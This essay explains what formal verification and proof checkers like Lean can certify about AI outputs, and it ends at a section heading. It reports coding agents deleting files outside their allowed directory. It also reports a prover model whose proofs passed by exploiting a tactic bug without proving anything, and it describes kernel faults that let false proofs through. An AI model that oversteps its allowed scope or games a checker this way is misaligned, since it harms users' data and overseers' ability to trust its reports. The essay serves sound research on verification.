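# What formal verification can certify about an AI system's outputs, and which safety properties are decidable

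## Claims, specifications and certificates

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a program, or some other formal object, meets a precise description of what it should do, with a machine checking each step of the proof. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. It can also be applied to the outputs of AI systems, which now write code faster than people can review it. An AI system can attach to some of its outputs a proof that a small, separate program checks, so that people who rely on those outputs need not trust the system that produced them. How much assurance this gives depends on what is proved, since a proof that one answer is right is much weaker than a proof that the system will never do harm.

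An AI system might report, for example, that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes some work, but anyone can check them by multiplying 83 by 97. The check is the same whether the system tried divisors in turn, used the fact that 8,051 = 90² − 7², or guessed.

A *specification* is a precise formal statement of what an output or system must satisfy. Here it might require two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Without "both greater than 1", the answer 1 × 8,051 would pass. A *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence for a claim, and a *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects that evidence in finite time. The pair (83, 97) is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. It is not a certificate that 83 and 97 are prime, because although they are, multiplying them does not show this.

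In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argued that all complex software should deliver a certificate with each output. One of their examples, put in terms of people, is the problem of splitting a group into two teams so that no two rivals share a team. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also provides the two teams if the answer is yes, or a ring of rivals of odd length if the answer is no. For example, Ann is a rival of Bob, Bob of Carol, and Carol of Ann. If teams are assigned alternately around such a ring, the last person lands on the same team as the first, who is a rival. To check a no, the user has to understand why an odd ring rules out a split, but doesn't have to know that every impossible group contains such a ring or how the program found this one.

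A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it accepts every true claim of its kind. A checker can have one property without the other. One that rejects everything is sound but useless, while some partial checks in arithmetic are complete but unsound. McConnell and colleagues trace their idea back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check for multiplication. The old schoolroom method of casting out nines is another. It sums the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains, then tests whether the product of the factors' digits reduces to the same digit as the claimed answer. For 83 × 97 = 8,051, the factors reduce to 2 and 7, and their product, 14, reduces to 5, as does 8,051. The method accepts every correct product, so it is complete, but 8,501 also reduces to 5, so it accepts 83 × 97 = 8,501 and is unsound.

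Soundness matters more than completeness where safety is at stake. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote checkers for the answers of automated logic solvers, with neither the agents nor the solvers trusted. Completeness was not a goal. A checker that rejects a correct certificate loses some coverage, but one that accepts a bad certificate gives false assurance that a solver's mistaken answer is right.

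Verification always relies on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted certificate to establish its claim. For the factoring claim, this includes the processor, the multiplication routine, the code that reads the digits and prints the verdict, and the judgment of whoever wrote the specification. It does not include the AI system that found the factors. Philipp's list for a much larger project is similar. It includes the core of a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs), several compilers, the routines that read input and print verdicts, the tools that guard the specifications, and the people who review them. He does not consider attacks on the hardware or the operating system.

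### One output, one program, one deployed system

One example of a safety rule is that an assistant cleaning a directory (a folder on a disk) must never delete a file outside it. Coding agents have broken this rule. Tom's Hardware reported that a Google Antigravity user's agent set out to clear a project's cache and apparently ran the deletion command on the root of the drive.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a subtler failure, which a developer reported in a since-deleted post. The developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do eleven repair jobs on copies of some files and told it to leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218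 live files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the cleanup script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it protected only the junctions, not the folders nested below them. A usable specification must therefore define "outside" by where a file is actually stored, whatever its path looks like.

One can try to prove something about a single output of this assistant, the program that produces the outputs, or the whole deployed system.

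Suppose the assistant submits only a list of files it proposes to delete. A checker can follow every link, find each file's real location, and accept the list if every file is inside the directory. Acceptance proves this only for the list that was checked.

A proof about the program would cover every list it could produce, for any directory, but would take much more work. McConnell and colleagues recommend certificates for single outputs because it is often easy to show that one output is correct even when it is hard to prove the program correct. If a neural network draws up the lists, the proof has to be about the network, which is a very large formula with learned numbers in it, and there may be no readable program text to reason about.

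The deployed system is larger still. It includes the tools the assistant can call, its permissions, the operating system, and any other agents working on the same machine. A statement that is true of one component can be false of the whole system. In *Critical incident*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user reported that the agent had deleted a Documents folder outside the project. A reply explained that the product's protection for external files limits only the tools for editing and writing files, and does not apply to deletion commands in the terminal. Even a proof that this protection was flawless would not have prevented the deletion. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, state that agents which are provably safe on their own can still produce unsafe behaviour as a group. A proof also describes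 a mathematical model, which differs from any deployed system. According to Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, the proof carries over only if the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot.

### Decidable and confirmable questions

A question is *decidable* when one algorithm always halts with the right yes or no for every case. For example, we can find out whether the assistant will delete an outside file within its first 10,000 steps on a particular directory by simulating those steps and checking. This question is decidable because the same method works for any program, any directory and any number of steps. Settling a single case with a clever argument would not be enough to show that.

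Without the limit, the question becomes whether the assistant will ever delete an outside file. If it will, the simulation eventually reaches the deletion. If it won't, the simulation may run forever, and an observer cannot tell a harmless assistant from one that has not yet deleted a file. A question is *confirmable* (textbooks say semi-decidable) when a procedure can eventually establish every true yes, though it may never establish a no. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. For some confirmable questions, no algorithm can establish every true no.

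A program can confirm every true yes answer to a question exactly when each of those answers has a certificate that a program can check. For example, a certificate that the assistant deletes an outside file can be the number of the step at which it does so, and the checker runs the assistant for that many steps. Pérez-Acle gives the general argument. If every true yes has a certificate, a program can confirm each one by trying all possible certificates in turn until the checker accepts. Conversely, if some procedure confirms every true yes, the number of steps it needs can serve as the certificate. The argument puts no limit on how long the search takes, so a certificate that is quick to check may still be impractical to find.

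### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements on a running program into two kinds, which Leslie Lamport first described in 1977. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. For the assistant, "never delete a file outside the directory" is a safety property and "eventually finish cleaning" is a liveness property.

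Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of σ. Then P is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at a definite point, after which no continuation β can put things right:

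if σ ∉ P, then there is an *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

P is a liveness property if no finite beginning α is ever beyond rescue:

for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

The phrase "no continuation can put things right" applies even if the damage is later repaired. A run that deletes a file and then restores it from a backup still contains the deletion, so it violates the property.

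Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "clean this directory and delete nothing outside it", cleaning the directory is the liveness part and deleting nothing outside it is the safety part. The distinction matters because an assistant that does nothing satisfies the safety part. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety property. "Finish within ten minutes" is a safety property because any violation is definite once the ten minutes are over.

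The definition also explains why it is easier to show that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If the assistant deletes an outside file at step 4,012, the record of those steps permanently refutes the safety property. A record of 4,012 harmless steps doesn't prove the property, because the program may violate it at the next step. If the program halts, its record settles whether that run was safe. But people want assurance about all runs, including those on directories nobody has created yet. A *universal safety claim* says that a system satisfies a safety property on every input and for all time, and no finite collection of clean runs can prove one.

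### Testing and proof

Testing collects such runs. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the reliability of programs* that debugging is an inadequate way to make programs correct and that programmers must prove them correct instead. He is still usually cited for the view that tests can reveal bugs but never rule them out. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra allowed an exception for functions with only finitely many possible inputs, since one can try them all. Kang and Kim would call that a proof rather than a test, because the list of cases is known to be complete.

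The ten repair jobs that went well were accurate evidence about only those ten jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a more awkward case. The agent was testing whether a cleanup script would recognise the user's home directory as a dangerous target for deletion, and the script did. The test's own cleanup step then reused the variable that held the target and deleted the home directory. The test result was correct, but the test did not examine the step that caused the deletion.

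A proof has to cover infinitely many runs in a finite number of lines, and for safety properties the standard tool is an *invariant*: a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step, and so holds in every run. If the condition also excludes the bad event, as Kang and Kim require in their version of the definition, the safety property follows. Here is how it goes for a simple cleaning program. The program keeps a list of items to deal with. At the start the list contains only the directory itself. At each step the program takes one item off the list and applies one of these rules:

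- if the item is a file, delete it;
- if it is an ordinary folder, add its contents to the list;
- if it is a link, drop it without following it.

The invariant has to include two conditions, that the program has deleted no outside file and that every item on the list is inside the directory. The first condition holds at the start and excludes the bad event, but one cannot show that every step preserves it without the second. On its own, it allows a state in which an outside file is on the list, and the next step could delete that file.

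This condition holds at the start, when the program has deleted nothing and the list holds only the directory. If the next item is a file, it is inside the directory, so deleting it preserves the condition. If it is an ordinary folder, its contents are also inside the directory, so adding them to the list preserves the condition too. If it is a link, the program drops it, which changes neither half of the condition. By induction, the condition holds after any number of steps, however many files the directory contains. The proof doesn't require running the program, but it does assume that no other program interferes, for instance by swapping a folder for a link just after the cleaning program has looked at it. Proving the liveness property that the program finishes requires a different argument, based on a quantity that shrinks with every step and cannot shrink forever, such as the number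 of items still to be handled.

If the program treats links as ordinary folders, the contents of a folder elsewhere join the list and the second half of the condition fails. The proof then fails at that rule, before the program has touched any files. The script in the Claude Code incident, if TechRadar describes it correctly, had a rule for the junctions but treated the folders below them as ordinary ones. Proving it safe would have required showing that those folders were inside the test copy, but they were outside it.

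## How a proof checker certifies a mathematical result

The proof about the cleaning program takes a few paragraphs of English, and a reader has to judge whether each step follows. A proof assistant checks each step mechanically instead. Mathematics is the simplest example because a theorem concerns only formal objects, with no disk, user or operating system to model.

Anthropic and OpenAI used the proof assistant Lean for many of their mathematical results in 2026. Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, after creating Z3, a solver that searches for proofs automatically. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs because a minor edit to the code could break them. People can store a Lean proof and check it again, and a small core called the *kernel* checks every inference in it.

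### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The expression 38 has the type of natural numbers, so a compiler can reject code that uses it as a word. Mathematical statements are also types in Lean, and a proof of a statement is an expression, or *term*, of that type. Proving a theorem therefore means writing a term of the right type, and Lean checks the proof by checking that the term has that type.

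The logical connectives fit this scheme. A term of type p ∧ q ("p and q") is an ordered pair of a proof of p and a proof of q. A term of type p → q ("if p, then q") is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The statement `False` is a type that should have no terms. A proof of `False` would yield a proof of any statement, so people who look for bugs in Lean try to prove `False`.

Here is a two-line proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", adapted from the article *Lean (proof assistant)* on Kris Yotam's wiki:

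```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨x, y⟩ => ⟨y, x⟩
```

The first line names the theorem, lets p and q be any propositions, and gives the statement after the second colon. The second line is the term, a function that takes a pair, x and y, and returns them in the opposite order.

To check the term, the kernel assumes an input of type p ∧ q, so x has type p and y has type q. The output must have type q ∧ p, so its first part must be a proof of q, and y is one. Its second part must be a proof of p, and x is one, so the kernel accepts the term. If the output had been written ⟨x, y⟩ instead, the kernel would have rejected the term, because x is a proof of p where the type requires a proof of q. The check does not depend on what p and q mean or whether they are true.

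### The elaborator and the kernel

People seldom write such terms by hand. The same article also proves the theorem with *tactics*, which are commands that work backwards from the goal. One tactic splits "q and p" into two goals, and two more close them with the right and left halves of the hypothesis. Another version uses only the tactic `grind`, which searches for a proof. Lean's *elaborator* runs these commands, fills in whatever the author left implicit, and produces a term. In every version, the kernel receives only a term and the type it is supposed to have.

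The term is the certificate, and the kernel checks it. The elaborator, the tactics and any AI system that chose them correspond to whoever found 83 and 97. If a tactic has a bug and builds a term of the wrong type, the kernel rejects the term. Lean's developers can therefore add complicated search procedures without enlarging the trusted base.

The kernel also has to compute. For example, if a file defines `large` as 38 and claims that 37 < `large`, the kernel must replace `large` with its definition and evaluate the comparison. More generally, it must test whether two expressions become equal after it unfolds the definitions in them. This test is sound but incomplete, so the kernel may reject a correct proof or run out of time on it.

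### Axioms

A proof can also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1 and 13 on a twelve-hour clock. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, and it yields the rule that every statement is either true or false. The proof of `swap_parts` uses none of these axioms.

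Logicians have shown that Lean's theory is consistent (free of contradiction) exactly when ordinary set theory, extended with infinitely many very large sets called inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. We have to assume that this extended set theory is consistent, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Authors can add their own axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line, and the kernel would be right to accept the proof because the statement follows from itself. The placeholder `sorry` also relies on an axiom, called `sorryAx`, to close any goal, so that people can leave gaps while they work. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies only that the theorem follows from the axioms on that list, so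 anyone who relies on the theorem has to read the list.

### The propose-and-check loop

A language model can write Lean proofs as it writes any other code. It proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again if Lean rejects it. Searching for a proof can confirm that a statement has one, but can't in general establish that it has none, so a thousand failed attempts do not show that the statement is false, or even that it lacks a proof.

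*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes one such loop. One copy of a model suggests four possible intermediate steps in ordinary language. A second copy writes two complete Lean proofs based on each step, and a third scores how promising each step looks. The program adds that score to the share of proofs that compile, and uses the total to choose which step to build on next. Four rounds make 32 attempts per problem. With the model Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, this search solved 26 of the 659 competition problems in the PutnamBench benchmark, while 32 independent attempts per problem solved 18.

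Developers also use Lean's results to train models. In one method, they add the accepted proofs to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. In another, reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded when Lean accepts its output, which makes it more likely to produce similar outputs. No person has to grade the proofs, but training can also reward outputs that make Lean report success without a valid proof.

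Many agents can also use the loop together. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, took eleven days in August 2026 to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic (2026), the agents posted cards to a shared graph, each with one theorem statement, and completed a card once a proof had passed. An agent could therefore build on another agent's theorem without having to trust that agent. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines and depends only on the three standard axioms.

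### Faults outside the kernel

Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model trained to prove theorems, compiled without proving their theorems. Its developers reported that these proofs exploited a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. When the search failed, the tactic left a placeholder, and under some conditions Lean gave no explicit warning of it. A text search for `sorry` found nothing in these proofs, but they depended on `sorryAx`.

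Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every compiled proof from three models on four benchmarks. They found proofs of this kind only from the DeepSeek model, and only on PutnamBench, where the audit cut its scores sharply:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
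| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Making four times as many independent attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but only one of the five passed the audit. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false successes to the search method, and at 128 attempts the share of false successes was about the same with independent attempts (8 of 18) as with search (19 of 44). Search found more real proofs and also more fake ones. These are single runs on one benchmark, so small differences mean little.

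The kernel did its job here, because it recorded the extra axiom. The mistake was to rely on the front end's report of success.

The ordinary tactic `decide` has the kernel carry out a computation step by step. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the computation to machine code, which runs much faster, and adds the outcome as an explicit axiom. This widens the trusted base, because the compiler and all the compiled library code must also be correct.

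Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what can happen if they are not. The security firm was testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition on extreme inputs. This disagreement led to a contradiction, which made it possible to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed the proof with its usual check marks. `#print axioms` revealed the problem by listing a fourth axiom next to the standard three. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

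### Faults in the kernel

A fault in the kernel is worse, because the list of axioms can then show no sign of a problem. Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five faults that allowed a proof of `False`, four in the kernel and one in the software it runs on.

Some of these attacks work because a Lean file can contain programs, such as tactics, that run while Lean compiles it. Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious program of this kind could make a kernel running in the same process accept a bad proof. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, which fixed the bug on 22 July, point out that such a program already had cruder ways to do this.

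A more serious fix came six days later. Ramana Kumar had discovered that the kernel's treatment of certain nested data types let part of a definition bypass the type checker. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, an attacker could exploit this bug even against Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs.

The other three came from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models to attack the kernel. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, of 14 September, describe them:

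- The kernel's equality test misses some true equalities, which does no harm on its own. But a cache combined earlier answers and supplied some of the missing ones, so the verdict on two expressions could depend on what the kernel had compared before.
- When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not and skipped a safeguard. It should have rejected the proof.
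- A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow and corrupt the memory of the running kernel.

The same release requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound. So the multiplication routine is part of Lean's trusted base, as it was for the factoring claim.

Selsam's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input and, according to the notes, matter for proofs from an untrusted source. This reassures a mathematician worried about honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring about an AI system, which is an untrusted source and may have learned from millions of rewards to produce whatever Lean accepts. The DeepSeek model exploited a known and rather simple bug. The records of these five bugs don't show a model using any of them to collect a reward, but models helped find at least four.

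### Checking the checker

Jason Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat server that a tool for checking untrusted proofs may reject a few valid proofs it cannot handle, but must never accept an invalid one. He said its developers should treat any such failure as seriously as a bug in the kernel. Philipp's project followed the same preference for soundness over completeness.

Comparator starts from a challenge file that contains the statements, with `sorry` in place of the answers. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives an example in which a solution supplies the number 38 for `large` and a proof that 37 < `large`. Comparator then checks that the solution answers the challenge as written. A solution that changed 37 to 3 would fail even if its proof were valid. SafeVerify does a similar job. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it compares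 a submission with a target file, permits only the three standard axioms, and rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which label code that bypasses some of Lean's usual checks.

Separating a proof from its original file also makes checking it safer. Lean can export the finished terms as plain data. Another program can then check each term without running the tactics or other programs in the original file, so a malicious program in that file can't interfere with the checker.

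That other program can be a different kernel. Lean's list includes the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean, which is in Lean itself, and anyone can submit another to a public site that runs them against each other. The usual argument for this, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The faults of 2026 put that argument to the test:

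| Fault | Location | What still stopped the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Missing `apply?` warning | Front end | List of axioms |
| Compiled text function | Compiled library code | List of axioms |
| Bug fixed in 4.32.1 | Kernel | Comparator |
| Nested data types (4.32.2) | Kernel | nanoda, unless the proof also exploited a bug in nanoda |
| Cache (4.34.0) | Kernel | nanoda |
| Test for propositions (4.34.0) | Kernel | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
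| Memory counter (4.34.0) | Lean's runtime | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

The right second kernel would have helped in each of the last four cases. nanoda shared the faulty test for propositions. lean4lean probably did not, but as a Lean program it presumably relies on the runtime that had the memory fault. Kumar also built a single proof that exploited both the nested-types bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two kernels are therefore much better than one, but multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would be a mistake, especially when someone is trying to fool both.

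A checker can also come with a proof of its own correctness. Two of the checkers in the Riemann Hypothesis case, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that, if set theory is consistent, they cannot accept a false proof. Such a proof rules out design mistakes that several kernels might share, including flaws in Lean's logic. It doesn't cover the processor, or the compiler unless someone has verified that too.

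### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge admitted in the four-page note announcing the result that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

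The proof was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). No one had read all of it, so confidence in it depended almost entirely on the checkers.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) issued a joint statement the next day, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full. They certified that the theorem's statement and its proof were both correct, using four criteria from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before the announcement.

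First, the formal statement had to be the right one. Alpöge's library proves the version in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised this statement, long before this proof. Next, the library had to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. To show that the library proved the right statement, the communities put Mathlib's version in a separate file that imported nothing else, and Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the theorem matched it. Last, the proof had to be valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers in different programming languages all accepted the export.

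Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public record of his own checks, and Head Topics reports the times from it. nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 27 minutes and 42 seconds, which is more than 10,000 lines a second, and con-leche took about 3 minutes and 15 seconds. lean4lean also accepted all 175,187 files, though five first hit a limit on the number of computation steps and passed after Sutherland raised it. Those five initial failures were failures of completeness and only delayed the check.

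ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof. Two of Sutherland's runs with the official kernel were still running on 22 November, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. The joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, so presumably someone else's run had finished.

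unwire.hk, a technology site in Hong Kong, reports that Sutherland checked five main theorems and that all of them depend only on the three standard axioms. They include a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the many other functions to which mathematicians would like to extend it. Alpöge expects the method to reach the Extended Riemann Hypothesis as well, according to TheZvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. That expectation may be well founded, but no checker has certified it.

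No one certified that the proof explains anything, either. The communities wrote that they looked forward to work on its new ideas. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A checker can contribute to that acceptance but cannot meet any of the three conditions by itself. The listing therefore doesn't mean the institute had found a fault.

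### Can proofs outrun the checkers?

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts, about 22 per cent. Readers of the other 560 have to rely on ordinary mathematical arguments, which someone must find the time to check.

Computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argued against formal program verification with Alan Perlis in 1979. They hold that a proof becomes knowledge only when people read, criticise and absorb it, and that machines now produce proofs far faster than people can do this. They also argue that Lean does not solve this problem, because its kernel is fallible software that runs on other fallible software. They expect machines to produce so many proofs that some will expose flaws in the kernel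 and be accepted despite containing errors.

They are right that human attention is scarce. *Understanding AI* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 900 pages long, without AI assistance. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they were still working through it. Computer proof checkers seem less likely to fall behind. Several programs checked 17 million lines within a day or two, and anyone with more proofs to check can use more computers.

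DeMillo and Lipton also mistakenly list the model's own reasoning among the things a mathematician must trust; the checkers do not rely on it. DeMillo and Lipton add that OpenAI withdrew and revised several manuscripts because of errors. This would be evidence against Lean only if those manuscripts were among the 162, and they do not claim that.

Their evidence about the kernel is more serious. They report that Lean accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a well-publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers generated by a simple rule, and that nanoda missed the errors because the two checkers shared "architectural blind spots". They don't identify the bug. If it was the one that Lean 4.32.2 fixed, as the detail about nanoda suggests, their explanation is wrong, because nanoda did not have that bug and the false proof had to exploit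 a second, unrelated bug to get past it. The faulty test for propositions would have been a better example of a shared flaw, since nanoda had it too.

They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false theorem enters a shared library and everything built on it becomes worthless. They are right logically, since anything can be proved from a single contradiction. But Lean proofs are stored, so once a faulty kernel is fixed, the old proofs can be checked again. A false theorem would then fail, along with everything that depended on it. lean4lean can already check all of Mathlib, taking 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. The danger is greatest after someone discovers a bug and before it is fixed, or if the person who discovers it doesn't report it. Each bug in the table became public because someone reported it.

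More computers do not speed up reading the formal statements. The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually easy case because it involved one famous statement whose formal version experts had already vetted. A catalogue of several hundred problems needs hundreds of formal statements, many with their own definitions. DeMillo and Lipton report that mathematicians were spending days on OpenAI's definitions to find out whether they matched the intended question.

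## From a sentence to a formal statement

The mathematicians who spent days on OpenAI's definitions were checking a translation into formal language, and a kernel cannot do that check. Researchers call the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements *autoformalisation*. Language models have made it practical, but their translations are not guaranteed to be accurate.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it works. An obvious specification is that the output is in order, which means that for any two positions i < j,

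output[i] ≤ output[j].

A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The proof is short, and the kernel would correctly accept it. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. If this means only that every number in either list appears in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The usual solution is to require that every number occurs equally often in both lists. Writing < instead of ≤ makes the specification too strict, since no program can then meet it when the input has a repeated number.

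### How a formal statement goes wrong

The program that returns an empty list satisfies a statement that is too weak. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers in Lean, and finds similar statements. One problem, from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove an inequality about triangles and determine when equality holds. Several versions in circulation omit the second part.

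A proof of a weak statement can also be mistaken for a discovery. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's open problems, but this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. People noticed the mistake only when Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Leaving out a hypothesis has the opposite effect. The theorem then covers more cases, so it is stronger and may be false. One problem in the CombiBench collection asks for a proof that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, and if they all coincide there is only one midpoint.

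Ammanamanchi and colleagues list missing hypotheses among the omissions that make a statement weaker. I think this is wrong, and so is their main example, a textbook exercise in linear algebra. Its Lean version omits the condition that a certain vector space is finite-dimensional, and they write that the theorem needs this condition. But the theorem holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean version is a correct generalisation. Deciding whether two statements match is evidently hard even for people auditing them.

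A statement of the form "if p, then q" is *vacuously true* when p can never hold. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite periodic word with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" as the hypothesis that the word has no period smaller than N. But 0 is smaller than N, and every word has period 0, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies the hypothesis, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

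Wrong definitions are harder to notice. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem in the FormalMath collection compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains M. In the Lean version, b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is 4 or less, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. M then contains N, which makes the statement to be proved false even though every symbol in it looks right.

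### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of the five collections, which have 10,318 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

Neither figure is an error rate. Several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, so one defect can count several times. Many warnings are harmless, and a language model classified 35 per cent of those on the ProverBench collection as false alarms. About half of the 398 seem to arise because ProverBench's files declare the statements to be proved as axioms. FormalMath, the largest collection, gives a better idea of the scale, with 141 certified issues among 5,560 problems. The number of defects there is probably higher, because these checks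 cannot detect a statement that is true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

They asked language models to compare each problem with its Lean version and find mismatches in meaning. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. It could reduce how much a person has to read, but a person would still need to check what it flagged.

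Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 provably defective statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to solve, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing statements in the ProofNet collection that were too weak lowered scores.

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) used simpler material. It took 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which an agent based on Google's Gemini had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to resolve 147 of them. Adamczewski then rechecked its submissions with Comparator, which rejected those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. The total fell to 144.

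Human reviewers had found no mistranslations among the 44 conjectures that an earlier system resolved. Adamczewski did not review the rest, and thinks it likely that at least some are mistranslated. He also expects mistranslated conjectures to be easier to resolve than correctly translated ones. If so, they make up a larger share of the conjectures announced as solved than of the whole collection.

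### Checking answers against a policy

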